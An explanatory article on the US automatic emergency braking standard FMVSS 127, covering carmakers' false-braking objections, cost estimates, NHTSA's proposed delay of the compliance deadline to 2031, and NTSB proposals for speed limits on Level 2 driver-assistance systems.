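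### False braking and cost

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024, but NHTSA made only minor changes that November. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this a "disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", according to the National Law Review. The Alliance went to court in January 2025. It argues that current technology can't realistically avoid a vehicle ahead when the car is travelling at 62 mph, and that cars meeting the standard would brake erratically, according to Boursorama's translation of a Reuters story, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

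There is some physics behind the complaint about erratic braking. To get past a stopped car, a driver has to move about 2 metres sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² (both figures are assumptions), this takes

√(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.9 seconds

at any speed. A car at 25 mph can wait until 0.6 seconds before impact to brake, by which time it is too late to swerve. So if AEB acts at that point, it does not interfere with a driver who had a plan. At 62 mph, it has to act 1.5 seconds before impact, when a driver who is about to change lanes still has time to do so. Some of those drivers will experience the braking as a false alarm, even though the sensors detected a real vehicle.

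This objection is much weaker when a Level 2 system is steering, because a driver with both hands off the wheel is probably not about to swerve, and the software can check the steering. A carmaker could let AEB act earlier in that mode without annoying drivers who steer for themselves.

Braking for harmless objects is a separate problem. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes complaints that current systems on heavy trucks brake for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a curve. NHTSA has been investigating such braking on certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. FMVSS 127 doesn't apply to trucks of that size, but their sensors detect the same harmless objects as those on the lighter vehicles it covers.

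In the standard's two tests for false braking, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road or when passing between two parked cars. These are sensible choices, since metal on the road gives a strong radar echo. But two staged tests can't show whether a car brakes for one in a thousand harmless structures or one in a hundred thousand. The industry's concern about this is reasonable, although a lower speed requirement would not fix the problem. A limit on false braking per mile, checked against data from cars on the road, would address it more directly.

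NHTSA estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. With about 15 million new cars and light trucks sold in the US each year, the cost is around $24 per vehicle. If both estimates refer to one year's new vehicles, as they seem to, the cost could be 17 times as high without exceeding the benefits. The calculation assumes that carmakers can meet the standard, which they dispute.

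NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. That is less than 1 percent of US road deaths, perhaps because most new cars already have some form of AEB. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 each had done so in at least 95 percent of its vehicles, according to Boursorama. The promise did not specify how well AEB had to work at 60 mph in the dark.

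### The proposed delay

The May 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029, to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031, with one more year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The speed requirements also remain in place, although NHTSA is asking for data on whether carmakers can meet them and on how often cars brake for no reason.

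NHTSA has changed its view of the technology. Before adopting the rule, it cited its own 2020 research as evidence that testing at higher speeds was practicable, and the NTSB supported it. Now its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In the proposal, which Land Line quotes, NHTSA also worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then have to stop selling them.

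Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer and safety organisations and insurers, notes that carmakers already had more than five years. It also says the delay is hard to reconcile with the transportation department's effort to introduce driverless cars faster, since those cars also rely on automatic braking. In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey had already called the long lead time under the original deadline unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024).

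The difficulties of 2025 models are only moderate evidence for delaying the 2029 standard. Carmakers had little reason to meet it four years early, so their 2025 cars may not reflect the best they could build. Still, manufacturers choose sensors years before a model goes on sale, and a car designed in 2026 has to meet whatever rules apply in 2029. By NHTSA's estimate, two years without the standard would mean about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

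### Speed limits for Level 2 systems

FMVSS 127 sets no requirements for Level 2 systems. The NTSB wants such requirements, partly because it doubts that Level 2 makes cars safer. It cites an IIHS study of Nissans and BMWs, which found that cars with Level 2 features did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance functions.

In letters of April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the transportation department to issue guidelines for driver-assistance systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. It also asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking engaged, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set it. The guidelines would not bind carmakers even if the department agreed to issue them.

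A maximum speed would be a fairly direct way to prevent crashes into stopped vehicles. If a car can reliably stop for one from 62 mph but not from 75, its maker could limit hands-free driving to speeds below 62 mph until the brakes and sensors improve. Drivers would dislike a system that can't keep up with motorway traffic, and driving at 60 mph in a 70 mph lane carries some risk. The carmaker could instead allow the higher speed but require hands on the wheel above 62 mph, although the driver would still have to watch the road.
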